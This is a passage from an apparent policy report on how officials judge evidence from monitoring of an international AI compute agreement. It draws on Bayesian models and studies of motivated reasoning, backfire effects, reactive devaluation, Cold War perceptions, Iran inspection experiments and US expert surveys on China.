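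A fairly weak monitor can thus support an agreement, although a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. An official who thinks the rival's payoffs resemble Gan's may accept such a monitor. An official who thinks the rival would risk almost anything for supremacy will expect the monitor to deter little and will learn little from its clean reports. Gan's payoffs are illustrative, so they cannot show which official is right about any real country.

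In Gan's model, an observer also has reason to become harder to reassure as time passes, because both countries keep acquiring compute during the pause. After two years, the time needed to catch up has fallen from 12 months to 5.74. The monitoring effort that originally gave a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery would then give only about 17 per cent. More monitoring would help, but holding a cheat's chance of success to 10 per cent at the start would take about six times the effort needed for deterrence, and about three and a half times the most that either country in the example would be willing to pay for.

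### Telling bias from reasonable doubt

*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that for any person whose wishes affect their beliefs, there could be an unbiased person with different starting assumptions who would reach the same beliefs from any evidence. Comparing how hawks and doves react to evidence therefore cannot reveal which of them is biased. Finding assumptions that would justify someone's reaction also doesn't show that the person is unbiased.

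Researchers can make progress by measuring observers' uncertainty and their trust in the source before the evidence arrives. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, argue that people who start out equally uncertain and find a source equally credible should be equally affected by what it reports. If two officials agree on a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates, any report from it should multiply their odds that the rival is complying by the same number.

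The clearest sign of bias is that an observer's judgement of an instrument changes with its result. After a network of power sensors finds nothing, an official might say that it catches 30 per cent of violations, but after it raises an alarm, the same official might say 90 per cent. That would be selective acceptance. If the official looked for faults only because the result was unwelcome, it would also be *motivated scepticism*, which means examining unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence.

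Some change of opinion about an instrument is reasonable, however. Gerber and Green imagine a supervisor who has reviewed an employee's poor work and heard a dozen colleagues confirm that it is poor. If one more colleague then praises the employee, the supervisor may sensibly doubt that colleague's judgement. Similarly, the official who began at 80 per cent and saw a 50 per cent chance that the rival controlled the data should raise that second figure to about 79 per cent after one clean report from the better monitor. A change indicates bias when it is larger than Bayes' rule allows. Officials could make such bias easier to check for by writing down a monitor's expected error rates before they see its results.

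In an experiment reported in *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020), about 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime and immigration, each time giving a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or that it was lower, from a source that was either always right or always wrong. Since they considered both answers equally likely, the message gave them no reason to change their view of which kind of source had sent it.

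Participants nevertheless rated messages that suited their political party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler found it again with new participants a year later. Researchers could adapt the experiment to arms control by asking analysts to estimate how many chips a rival has hidden, then testing whether they trust a source more when it says the number is higher than their estimate. Thaler's result shows that the bias exists, but because it comes from party politics, it doesn't show how large the bias would be among people who assess a rival state.

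Another test varies the order of the evidence, which should not affect a Bayesian's final opinion. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning*, showed 1,500 Americans arguments about ballot proposals and told them which party's politicians supported each proposal either before or after the argument. The order had no detectable effect.

In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those defending the proposal were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than those attacking it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12 per cent. If this carries over to arms control, officials who have to defend a position on the rival are at greater risk of bias than the public. A government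 could test its analysts for this bias by giving some of them the monitoring data before telling them which country it concerns.

Clear evidence may leave less room for bias. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning*, Onishi (2026) found that after a video emerged in Partygate, a British scandal over government misconduct, even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower. The video was evidence of wrongdoing, and a clean report can seldom be as clear, because no video can show that a gathering never took place.

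### Whether reasonable people can move apart

The same report may also reassure one official and make another more suspicious. Psychologists have long regarded such *polarisation* as irrational. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting conclusions about whether it deters crime. Afterwards, both groups said they were surer of their original view.

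Gerber and Green agree that polarisation would usually be a sign of bias, since in a simple Bayesian model everyone moves towards the new evidence. But they doubt that polarisation is common. The 1979 experiment asked people whether their views had changed, while later researchers measured opinions before and after and found no polarisation in most cases. Gerber and Green also compared Democrats' and Republicans' approval of American presidents from 1953 to 1988 and found that the two groups generally moved together, with a correlation of 0.77 between their yearly changes. They allow an exception when people disagree about how reliable each piece of evidence is, and suggest that it might apply to relations between states, because observers interpret states' intentions so differently.

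*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that the exception is wider than it looks. Suppose two spectators of an unfinished chess game agree that white is winning but disagree about who is playing white. They will reasonably draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

Something similar could happen with a rival's compute accounts. Suppose that unedited accounts balance perfectly 60 per cent of the time if the rival is complying, because ordinary errors spoil the rest, and 10 per cent of the time if it is cheating. If the rival can edit the accounts, a cheating rival will make them balance 95 per cent of the time, while a complying one will leave them alone. Two officials accept these figures and use the same rule to update their estimates after receiving perfectly balanced accounts. The first initially saw a 20 per cent chance that the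 rival was cheating and a 10 per cent chance that it could edit the accounts, and now puts the chance of cheating at about 7 per cent. The second initially put those chances at 80 and 90 per cent, and now puts the chance of cheating at about 85 per cent.

The suspicious official also has to accept that accounts with some errors would be reassuring, and should lower the estimate from 80 to about 57 per cent. Bayes' rule could not justify a suspicion that would rise whatever the accounts showed. Dorst argues more generally that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, people cannot rationally predict which way their opinions will move, so predictable polarisation is irrational whatever their background beliefs. Dorst thinks that people do polarise predictably and that it can be rational, but has to give up the standard assumptions to say so. A government that keeps those assumptions can ask its officials,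 before an inspection, what they would conclude from each possible result.

Jern and colleagues also tested whether people reason as their analysis recommends. They asked 417 people to diagnose a fictional patient from two contradictory test results. In some cases the background information made it rational to become more certain of the original diagnosis. With a reminder that the two tests could not both be right, 43 per cent did so, compared with 22 per cent in a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain. People seem to take such background beliefs into account, but not consistently, so even when these beliefs could justify polarisation among officials, they may not be what caused it.

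### Trust in the rival's intentions

A state that plans to cheat when it can may still comply for years because it fears discovery. A clean report may therefore convince an observer that the rival is complying now but not reduce the observer's distrust, which concerns what the rival would do if it could gain by cheating.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models how states might reduce distrust through costly signals, actions that carry a real risk for the state that takes them. In this model, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd uses the model to discuss how the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West at the end of the Cold War.

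Bayes' rule helps to show which gestures would reassure a distrustful observer. A gesture that any state would make has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate, while one that is too dangerous for any state will never occur. Opening a sensitive data centre to foreign inspectors falls between these extremes. Suppose a state that meant to comply would do this 90 per cent of the time, and a state that meant to cheat only 20 per cent of the time. The official who began with an 80 per cent estimate of cheating would lower it to about 47 per cent after seeing the gesture. A clean report from the better monitor would then lower it to about 9 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without the gesture.

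In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and reported strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, though their volunteers had far less to lose than a government would.

*Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a later model in which one state answers cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. Even a hostile rival then has a strong reason to behave well, so good behaviour is weaker evidence of good intentions. Monitoring that deters cheating has the same effect. As it becomes more effective, an official can be more confident that the rival is complying but learns less from that compliance about what the rival would do if the monitoring failed.

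## Why distrust can lead people to reject evidence

Distrust of a rival rests on several beliefs, and a report that finds no violations is relevant to only some of them. An official may think that the rival government is deceptive by nature, that it has cheated before, that it can hide what it is doing, or that cheating would bring it a decisive advantage. Psychologists and political scientists have several explanations of how such beliefs lead people to reject evidence, which they have tested in studies of American domestic policy, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and the diplomacy of the 1930s and the Cold War. None of these studies concerns AI or asks people to judge the results of an inspection.

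### The beliefs that support distrust

The belief that the rival can hide its activities is the easiest to test. A third country could conceal a group of chips as an exercise, and the inspectors could try to find it. The result would help show a sceptic what share of violations the inspectors catch. Ordinary clean reports cannot settle whether the rival is hiding something, because someone who thinks it hides things well already expects the inspectors to find nothing.

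New documents may change a belief about past cheating, but a clean report on this year's training runs does not. The belief may also be correct. In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, assured his cabinet that Adolf Hitler would keep his word over Czechoslovakia. As Yarhi-Milo recounts in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), some ministers doubted this because Hitler had broken promises before. Germany invaded what remained of the country six months later.

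Compliance data cannot show whether a lead in AI would be decisive, because that depends on how the technology develops. Many people may also hold views on the question that are too vague for evidence to contradict. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, they could not say.

The belief that a government is deceptive by nature is the hardest to change, because a deceptive government that fears discovery will often behave like an honest one. Evidence that the regime has changed might weaken this belief, but only for observers who think such change is possible. A report by the research organisation RAND (1982) traced American disagreements over Soviet policy to a deeper disagreement about the nature of the Soviet system and its capacity for change. Two officials who differ on that point may agree on every technical detail of an inspection report yet draw different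 conclusions about what Moscow will do next.

### Friendly acts taken as weakness

Holsti (1962) argued in *The belief system and national images* that decision-makers act on their images of other states, whether or not those images are accurate. His case study of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, gave rise to the *inherent bad faith model*, in which an observer assumes that a rival is permanently hostile and attributes its friendly acts to weakness. Such an observer would take a Soviet troop cut only as a sign that Moscow could no longer afford the troops, and a troop increase as a sign of hostility, so neither would change the observer's image of the Soviet Union.

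*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* finds a similar habit in Dulles's public statements about Soviet disarmament efforts and the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death. An argument is self-sealing when its advocate can reinterpret any apparent objection as support. Dulles tended to credit good outcomes to his own side's efforts and blame bad ones on factors beyond his control. Someone who reasons this way can treat a Soviet concession as a success for American pressure and learn nothing from it about Soviet aims.

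Dulles's public statements as secretary of state may make him look more closed-minded than he was. If he had announced that Soviet intentions had improved, he might have found it harder to persuade allies to keep paying for their defence. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Dulles and President Eisenhower did change their perceptions of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but not until 1956, three years after Stalin's death. For an AI agreement, a three-year delay in changing such views could matter almost as much as never changing them.

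A rival may indeed be cooperating only because it is weak. A government under economic pressure might keep an agreement until it recovers and then break it, so an observer has some reason to discount its good conduct. But the observer makes a mistake if it treats both friendly and hostile acts as grounds for more suspicion, which Bayes' rule does not allow.

Dulles was an extreme case of a more common pattern. Holsti quotes the economist Kenneth Boulding's description of the typical national image, in which "the enemy is all bad" and one's own nation is spotless. Both sides can hold such *enemy images* at once. The political scientist James Richter argues that during the Cold War both governments adopted policies that harmed their own interests because of their images of each other. He also argues that negotiations suffered because each believed that accommodation would encourage the other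 to demand more.

An enemy image can survive contrary evidence because of *attribution*, the way people explain behaviour. They may attribute an enemy's bad conduct to its character but its good conduct to its circumstances. Suppose inspectors find an undeclared training run at a Chinese company. An American official may take it as proof that Beijing is dishonest, although the company might have hidden the run from its own government. If the inspectors find nothing, the same official may say that Beijing complied only because they were watching. That could well be true, since good monitoring deters cheating. The official is biased in considering circumstances only when the inspectors find nothing.

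### Why unwelcome evidence looks weaker

*Biased assimilation* is the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it fits one's existing view. The best-known demonstration is an experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford students who had answered a questionnaire. Each student read two invented studies that disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime, along with criticisms of both. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so neither conclusion always had the better method.

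The students rated how well each study was conducted, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points, so this part of the result looks solid. If it carries over to arms control, an official who distrusts a rival will rate a network of power sensors lower after it detects nothing than after it raises an alarm.

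*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and consequently judged them weaker. This resembles motivated scepticism, though the participants may have been reacting to what they believed rather than what they wanted to be true.

Extra scrutiny is sensible when a result is surprising. But every monitoring system has faults, and people find more of them the longer they look. An agency that spends a month on each clean report and a day on each alarm will find many more reasons to doubt the clean reports than the alarms, even if the same instruments produced both. It could avoid this by fixing the length and method of a review before the data arrive.

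The 1979 experiment is also famous for Lord and colleagues' claim that mixed evidence makes opposing groups disagree more. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more favourable to it by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had become less favourable by 1.7. Guess and Coppock found the same pattern when they asked the same question, but they do not think it supports the claim, because every student read both studies and there was no control group. This objection is separate from Gerber and Green's point that the students reported their own change of mind.

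Guess and Coppock therefore assigned almost 700 people at random to different combinations of studies on whether the death penalty deters crime. Some studies supported deterrence, some contradicted it and some were inconclusive. Among people who began with moderate views, each favourable study raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each unfavourable study lowered it by about as much. Among conservatives, who mostly supported the death penalty, each unfavourable study lowered belief by half a point. Unfavourable studies also lowered belief among people with the most extreme views, though the effect of favourable studies on them was too small to distinguish from zero.

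A study can change someone's mind even if they have a low opinion of it. Lord and colleagues showed that people rate unwelcome evidence as worse, but not that they ignore it.

### Whether evidence backfires

A *backfire effect* occurs when evidence against a belief strengthens it. This would be the worst case for verification, because each report that found no violations would make a distrustful observer more suspicious. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that backfire effects are rare, and that people with opposed views usually change their minds in the same direction and by similar amounts when they see the same evidence.

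In one of Coppock's experiments, some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Among 860 people recruited online, the article raised Republicans' support by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats' by 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, who are more like the readers of a compliance report, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29. The 0.29 increase is small enough that it might be due to chance. Ten days later, less than half of the effect on the professionals remained.

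None of these groups became more hostile to the tax on average, which counts against a backfire effect. But the Republicans, who liked the idea more to begin with, moved about twice as far as the Democrats. Coppock regards the difference as mild, and it is if the aim is to show that opponents can be persuaded, but it would be substantial in a study of how people discount evidence. The article also named its author's party, so part of the gap may reflect distrust of Republicans.

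Guess and Coppock found a smaller gap in an experiment with videos about the minimum wage. Videos in favour of raising it increased the preferred hourly wage by $1.51 among Democrats and $0.80 among Republicans. Videos against raising it cut the preferred wage by $1.38 among Democrats and $1.05 among Republicans. Both parties moved a little further when the message suited them, but the other side's videos still moved them most of that distance.

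Other researchers have looked for backfire effects and mostly failed to find them. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported some in 2010, but Coppock cites several later papers, including one by Nyhan and colleagues, as evidence that they are not the norm. Coppock also cites Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who tested more than fifty corrections of false claims and found that none backfired. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) reports that when ordinary citizens tried to persuade each other, even on divisive issues, far more attempts succeeded than backfired. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some people with moderate views became more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but this was infrequent. It might not be a sign of bias either, since Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people who evaluate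 evidence fairly can also polarise.

By the time the book came out in 2022, Coppock was calling backfire "rare to nonexistent". That seems right for arguments about domestic policy, but evidence about a rival state raises a further difficulty because the rival may have forged it.

In the book, Coppock imagines climate sceptics who see a 1 per cent chance that climate change is real and think scientists can write almost anything they like. They would expect a report of warming 99 per cent of the time if climate change were real and 98 per cent of the time if it were not. After reading such a report, they should raise their estimate from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent. An official who thinks Beijing can fake its compute records would have equally little reason to change their view after a clean report. An experiment could not detect a change that small, so a finding that clean reports have no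 effect would not show that people had refused to consider them.

Coppock also makes an exception for *group cues*, messages about which groups support a position. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats. A clean report could act as a group cue if the public first hears about it from a politician or, worse, from the rival's foreign ministry.

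Even if everyone moves in parallel, the gap between them may remain. In *Conversation among critics*, a panel discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist Diana Mutz asked whether parallel persuasion means that the two sides never converge. If each clean report lowers everyone's estimate of the chance of cheating by 5 percentage points, then after two reports a dove who began at 20 per cent would be at 10, and a hawk who began at 80 would be at 70. The dove might now accept an agreement that the hawk would still find reckless, although both had responded equally to the evidence.

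### Proposals that come from the other side

*Reactive devaluation* means thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested for it by changing which side participants thought a peace plan came from. Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

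People can also devalue a proposal because it comes from their political opponents at home. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to Israel's government, which was dovish at the time, Jewish hawks saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, much as Arab participants did, but Jewish doves did not. Similarly, an American who distrusts the president may discount a report that found no Chinese violations because the White House has endorsed it, whatever they think of China.

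The effect also works in reverse. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews read about a concession Israel had proposed. They viewed it more favorably when told that the Palestinians had rejected it.

Reactive devaluation, which means valuing a proposal less because an opponent supports it, can be reasonable. As *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out, when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it gives them some information. An inspection report that finds no violations differs from a peace plan because it states a fact about the rival's conduct and does not divide anything between the two sides. Reactive devaluation is therefore more likely to affect the choice of inspectors and equipment than the reading of results.

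If China readily accepted a particular sensor design, an American official might suspect that Chinese engineers knew how to defeat it. That suspicion would justify another technical review, but not rejecting the sensor outright. An agreement can only use equipment that both sides accept, so treating China's acceptance as a reason to reject equipment would rule out verification altogether.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

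People may also overlook evidence without ever judging it. This *selective attention* affects which evidence they look at, whereas motivated scepticism affects how they judge it. The two need different remedies, because better sensors might answer a sceptic's objections but will not influence a leader who never reads the results.

Yarhi-Milo studied how governments judged their adversaries' long-term intentions, using interviews with former officials and more than 30,000 archival documents. She compared British views of Nazi Germany with American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term. She found that leaders and intelligence services looked at different evidence. They would be expected to look at much the same evidence if observers judged intentions by military strength, or by actions that required the adversary to sacrifice something.

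Leaders gave a lot of weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions of the people they met. At the end of 1985, Reagan still thought the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was committed to traditional Soviet goals, but by mid-1988 he had changed his mind. Some of the reasons were substantial, including Gorbachev's acceptance of American terms on medium-range missiles, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and proposals for competitive elections. But Reagan also repeatedly cited his conversations with Gorbachev at four summits, and came to call him a friend.

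Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, saw the same events but did not change his view. He wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had given the United States exactly the missile treaty it wanted, and that neither this nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". Yarhi-Milo offers several possible reasons: Weinberger may have ignored evidence that contradicted his beliefs, he met Soviet leaders less often than Reagan did, and he seems to have treated Gorbachev's commitment to communism as the best guide to Soviet aims.

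The last of these fits an argument by the political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Yarhi-Milo quotes, that observers interpret even costly behaviour differently because they have different theories about which things go together. For example, one official may think that a country which lets anyone download its AI models probably has no secret project, while another sees no connection between the two. More such releases will reassure only the first official. This could be an ordinary disagreement about how the world works, so it does not by itself show that either official is biased.

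Reagan began his second term with views closer to Weinberger's than to those of his more moderate secretary of state, George Shultz. His later change shows that strong distrust does not have to be permanent. But personal impressions played a large part in that change, and they can mislead. Trust made Chamberlain selective about evidence, just as distrust made Weinberger selective. Chamberlain came away from meeting Hitler in 1938 with the impression of "a man who could be relied upon", and he had also warned his cabinet against giving too much credence to unchecked reports from unofficial sources.

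Intelligence services concentrated on what they could measure best, mostly military hardware. In estimates from 1985 to 1988, American intelligence agencies treated Gorbachev's proposals as tactics to gain time while the Soviet economy recovered. They did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz did. Yarhi-Milo also notes that the agencies reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then using those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

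The same circular reasoning could easily arise with AI. An agency that assumes China wants to hide chips may attribute most untraced chips to secret Chinese projects. The resulting estimate would look like evidence that China is hiding chips. An agency could guard against this by publishing how its estimate changes under different assumptions about China's aims.

These findings apply only in part to judgements about compliance. Yarhi-Milo studied beliefs about long-term intentions, all three of her cases concern democracies judging dictatorships, and she does not ask whether the observers were right. But if leaders neglect evidence that is abstract and colourless, they will tend to give less weight to a table of power readings from a data centre than to a handshake at a summit.

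### What each explanation predicts for a clean report

None of this research tested clean reports about AI, so the predictions in the table extend each explanation to a new case.

| Explanation | After a clean report about a distrusted state | After an alarm about the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent bad faith | The observer credits pressure or weakness and thinks no better of the regime | The observer feels confirmed |
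| Biased assimilation | The observer rates the monitoring as poor | The observer rates the same monitoring as good |
| Backfire | The observer becomes more suspicious | The observer becomes more suspicious |
| Reactive devaluation | The observer gives the report less weight if the rival produced or praised it | The observer may give the alarm more weight if the rival objects |
| Selective attention | A leader may not notice; analysts use it mainly to count hardware | A leader notices if the evidence is vivid, such as a photograph of a hidden site |
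| Parallel updating | Hawks and doves both become slightly less suspicious | Hawks and doves both become slightly more suspicious |

Several of these explanations could apply to the same person. A hawk might call a report that found no violations worthless but still lower their estimate of the probability of cheating by a few percentage points. A poll that asked only about the report's quality would then overstate their stubbornness. An experiment could separate the two judgments by asking about the report's quality and the probability of cheating in different questions, and by including a control group that sees no report. It could also detect selective attention by recording which documents participants choose to open. Experiments on Iran's nuclear programme come closer to this design than anything yet done on AI.

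## Experiments on inspections, compliance reports and a rival's signals

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) describes an experiment from April 2015, when Iran was negotiating with the United States and five other powers over limits on its nuclear programme. In it, 1,816 American adults read about offers from Iran and rated their trust in Iran from 0 to 10. The experiment concerns nuclear weapons rather than AI, but no published experiment seems to come closer to testing how distrustful people judge verification.

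### Iran's offers in 2015

The researchers varied how much inspection Iran would accept and what it offered on enrichment, the process that turns uranium into reactor fuel or, taken further, into material for a bomb. Each had three levels, which made nine combinations with about 200 people in each.

Full inspections raised trust by at least two points on average, a large change for a few sentences of text. Trust rose by about three points among the people most inclined towards international cooperation but did not change among those least inclined, so the two groups disagreed more as Iran's offers became stronger.

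Kertzer and his co-authors call this polarisation, but it was not a backfire effect, because wary participants did not become more suspicious when Iran offered more. The result also differs from Coppock's finding that arguments about domestic policy move people with different views in parallel.

Kertzer and colleagues say that theories of costly signals tend to treat the cost as a property of the signal, as if every observer would draw the same conclusion. They argue that the cost also depends on the observer, because people embrace information that fits their wider beliefs and dismiss information that does not. They interpret the results as motivated scepticism.

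### Whether the wary were biased

Some of the split could arise because reasonable people start with different levels of trust in Iran. Suppose Iran would offer full inspections 90 per cent of the time if it meant to comply, and each point on the trust scale represents 10 percentage points of confidence that it means to comply. The table uses these invented figures to show how far Bayes' rule would change different observers' confidence.

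| Confidence in Iran before the offer | Chance that an Iran planning to cheat would make the same offer | Confidence after the offer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 82% | +3.2 points |
| 20% | 20% | 53% | +3.3 points |
| 1% | 20% | 4% | +0.3 points |
| 20% | 80% | 22% | +0.2 points |

An observer who barely changes their estimate must either be nearly certain of Iran's bad faith, as in the third row, or think that a cheating Iran would offer inspections almost as readily as an honest one because it expected to defeat them. Ordinary suspicion does not explain so small a change, because someone who starts at 20 per cent should move as far as someone who is undecided.

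That last belief may be a considered view of what inspectors can find, or an excuse that people adopt after reading an offer they don't want to believe. Asking people beforehand how many violations they expected inspectors to catch would help to distinguish the two, since their attitude to international cooperation is only a rough guide to their expectations.

A higher trust score is ambiguous too, because it may reflect confidence in Iran's intentions or only in the inspections. Confidence in the inspections would be enough at first for an agreement on AI, but it would disappear if the inspections stopped.

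### Reports that Iran had complied

Unlike an offer to admit inspectors, which is a promise, a clean report describes what they found. Kertzer and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a clean report in a second experiment in April 2018, a month before President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran agreement. They told people that Iran had complied, as international inspectors had in fact reported. From both experiments, they concluded that the people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their beliefs.

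The later experiment still tested something simpler than a real dispute over compliance. People were given a conclusion, with no readings or photographs to interpret and no hint that the result might be uncertain. A verifier of AI training would more often face records that almost add up. Ambiguous data are easier to interpret as signs of cheating, so distrustful people might well differ more from others in how they judge them. The agreement was also nearly three years old by then, and someone who had already heard that Iran was complying had no reason to change their mind on hearing it again.

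By January 2022 Iran's record was more mixed, because it had begun breaking the agreement's limits the year after the American withdrawal. The polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans for their opinion of the agreement, gave them one argument for it and one against, and then asked again. About a quarter of them read arguments about trust. The main point in favour was that the agreement relied on inspectors, who had confirmed Iran's compliance up to the American withdrawal. The argument against was that Iran had later violated the agreement and had failed to help inspectors investigate nuclear material that it might not have declared.

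In this group, 29 per cent of the people who had supported the agreement changed their answer, mostly to "don't know". Only 16 per cent of those who had opposed it changed theirs, although they had just read that inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Even so, 10 per cent of the opponents in this group switched to supporting the agreement, compared with 4 to 6 per cent in the other three groups, whose arguments concerned allies, security or the general merits of the agreement.

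These results are too weak to conclude that evidence from inspectors persuades opponents better than other arguments do. The 10 per cent is fewer than 25 people, and the four groups' final opinions did not differ by more than chance could explain. No group answered twice without reading any arguments, so some of the changes may reflect people who had no settled opinion and answered differently the second time.

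Every pair of arguments reduced support for the agreement by 4 to 9 percentage points, even though each pair presented both sides. Most of the supporters who changed their answer became unsure rather than opposed. That shift could be enough to harm an agreement if the government needs public support to maintain it. A government that published a report finding no violations in a rival's AI work should expect critics to respond with counterarguments that make some of its own supporters less certain.

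### How American experts read China's signals

The Iran experiments used members of the public. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, showed statements from a rival to people who had made or studied American policy. In December 2022 they surveyed 255 policymakers from three administrations, 231 think-tank researchers, 789 academics and 1,931 members of the public about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building railways, ports and pipelines abroad. Some American analysts fear the programme will give China's navy access to foreign harbours.

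All participants read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, thought concerns about the programme in Africa were overstated. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that China was waiving and restructuring African countries' debts, which costs China money and counters the accusation that it lures those countries into debt to gain control of their assets. A third read that the programme could benefit everyone, including the United States. The fourth read that it was only fair to let China invest in Africa as the United States does, and that critics were applying a double standard. Participants then rated the threat to American interests on a scale from 0 to 6.

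Debt relief lowered the rating by half a point among think-tank researchers. No message reassured policymakers as a group. The appeal to fairness had the opposite effect, raising the rating by about 0.23 points among both policymakers and the public. The promise of mutual gains lowered it by about half a point among Republican experts, security experts and specialists on East Asia, although these groups disagree about much else on China.

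Only about 64 policymakers read each of the four versions of the text, so the seemingly discouraging result for them is uncertain. If their answers typically varied by 1.5 points around the average (an assumed figure), chance alone could easily produce a half-point difference between two groups of that size. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect on policymakers as large as the one it found among researchers, which is itself close to the smallest effect that such a small sample can detect. The public's reaction to the appeal to fairness is better supported, because about 480 people read each version.

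Another problem is that Wang was describing his own government's conduct. Debt relief is a costly signal only to a reader who believes that China is providing it. A policymaker who was unmoved may have doubted the foreign minister's word, or believed him and thought the relief irrelevant. In an arms-control agreement, confirmation by someone other than the rival would remove doubts about whether the rival had done what it claimed, but not doubts about whether those actions were relevant.

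Lin and Ralston suggest that people who do not see a rival as an equal may hear its demand for equal treatment as a challenge to their own country's position. This reaction could matter for AI inspections if China asked for its inspectors to have the same access to American data centres as American inspectors had to Chinese ones. An agreement would almost certainly need such terms, and it might help if someone other than China proposed them.

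The survey also showed that the choice of experts matters before any evidence arrives. Policymakers rated the threat between 0.82 and 1.07 points higher than the other groups, and Republican policymakers rated it 1.05 points higher than Democratic ones. Among the public, the gap between the parties was only 0.28 points. Security experts at think tanks rated the threat about half a point higher than their colleagues, while specialists on East Asia rated it 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than other experts. Lin and Ralston attribute these differences to professional training, though people may also choose a field that suits views they already hold. Either way, a panel of security experts and a panel of China specialists would probably start from different priors when judging the same compliance data.

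### Seeing the dispute from the other side

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer and fellow political scientists Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek had members of the public in China and the United States imagine the other side's point of view, which might help if people distrust a rival because they misunderstand its fears. Doing so changed which policies people preferred, but it often moved them towards escalation and away from cooperation.

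This makes sense if imagining the rival's position alarms people. An American who pictures how a permanent American lead in AI looks from Beijing might decide to offer reassurance, but might equally decide that Beijing has every reason to cheat, and then expect a clean report to be false. People's conclusions seem to depend on what they already believed.

Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how American officials understand China, considers perspective-taking necessary but warns that it has its own biases. American observers tend to put themselves at the centre and see the rival's choices in their own terms, while Chinese observers' perceptions tend to be adversarial. Abbe therefore recommends a broad set of measures, not empathy alone, to help Americans anticipate Chinese decisions.

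The experiment by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek also provides some rare evidence about people in China. They found the thinking behind the security dilemma in both China and the United States, but it was especially pronounced among the Chinese participants. The other experiments described here tested Americans or, in one case, Israelis, so they cannot show how Chinese officials or citizens would react to a clean report about American data centres. An agreement would depend on that reaction as much as on how Americans react to reports about China.

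### The same proposal with a Chinese partner

People can discount something because of the country it comes from, even when everything else about it is identical. Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, measured this in research funding, a different setting from arms control. They described a proposal to the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds research, and told participants that it had passed expert review, was unclassified and fell under no export controls. They told some participants that the American scientists' partners were in Germany, and told others that the partners were in China.

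One experiment covered 1,249 people in the American policy community, including think-tank staff, academics, and current and former officials. The other covered 7,154 scientists working in the United States. The table shows what percentage of each group chose each answer.

| Decision | Policy community, German partner | Policy community, Chinese partner | Scientists, German partner | Scientists, Chinese partner |
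|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund it | 68.2 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 29.7 |
| Fund it with conditions | 29.6 | 59.8 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Do not fund it | 2.3 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

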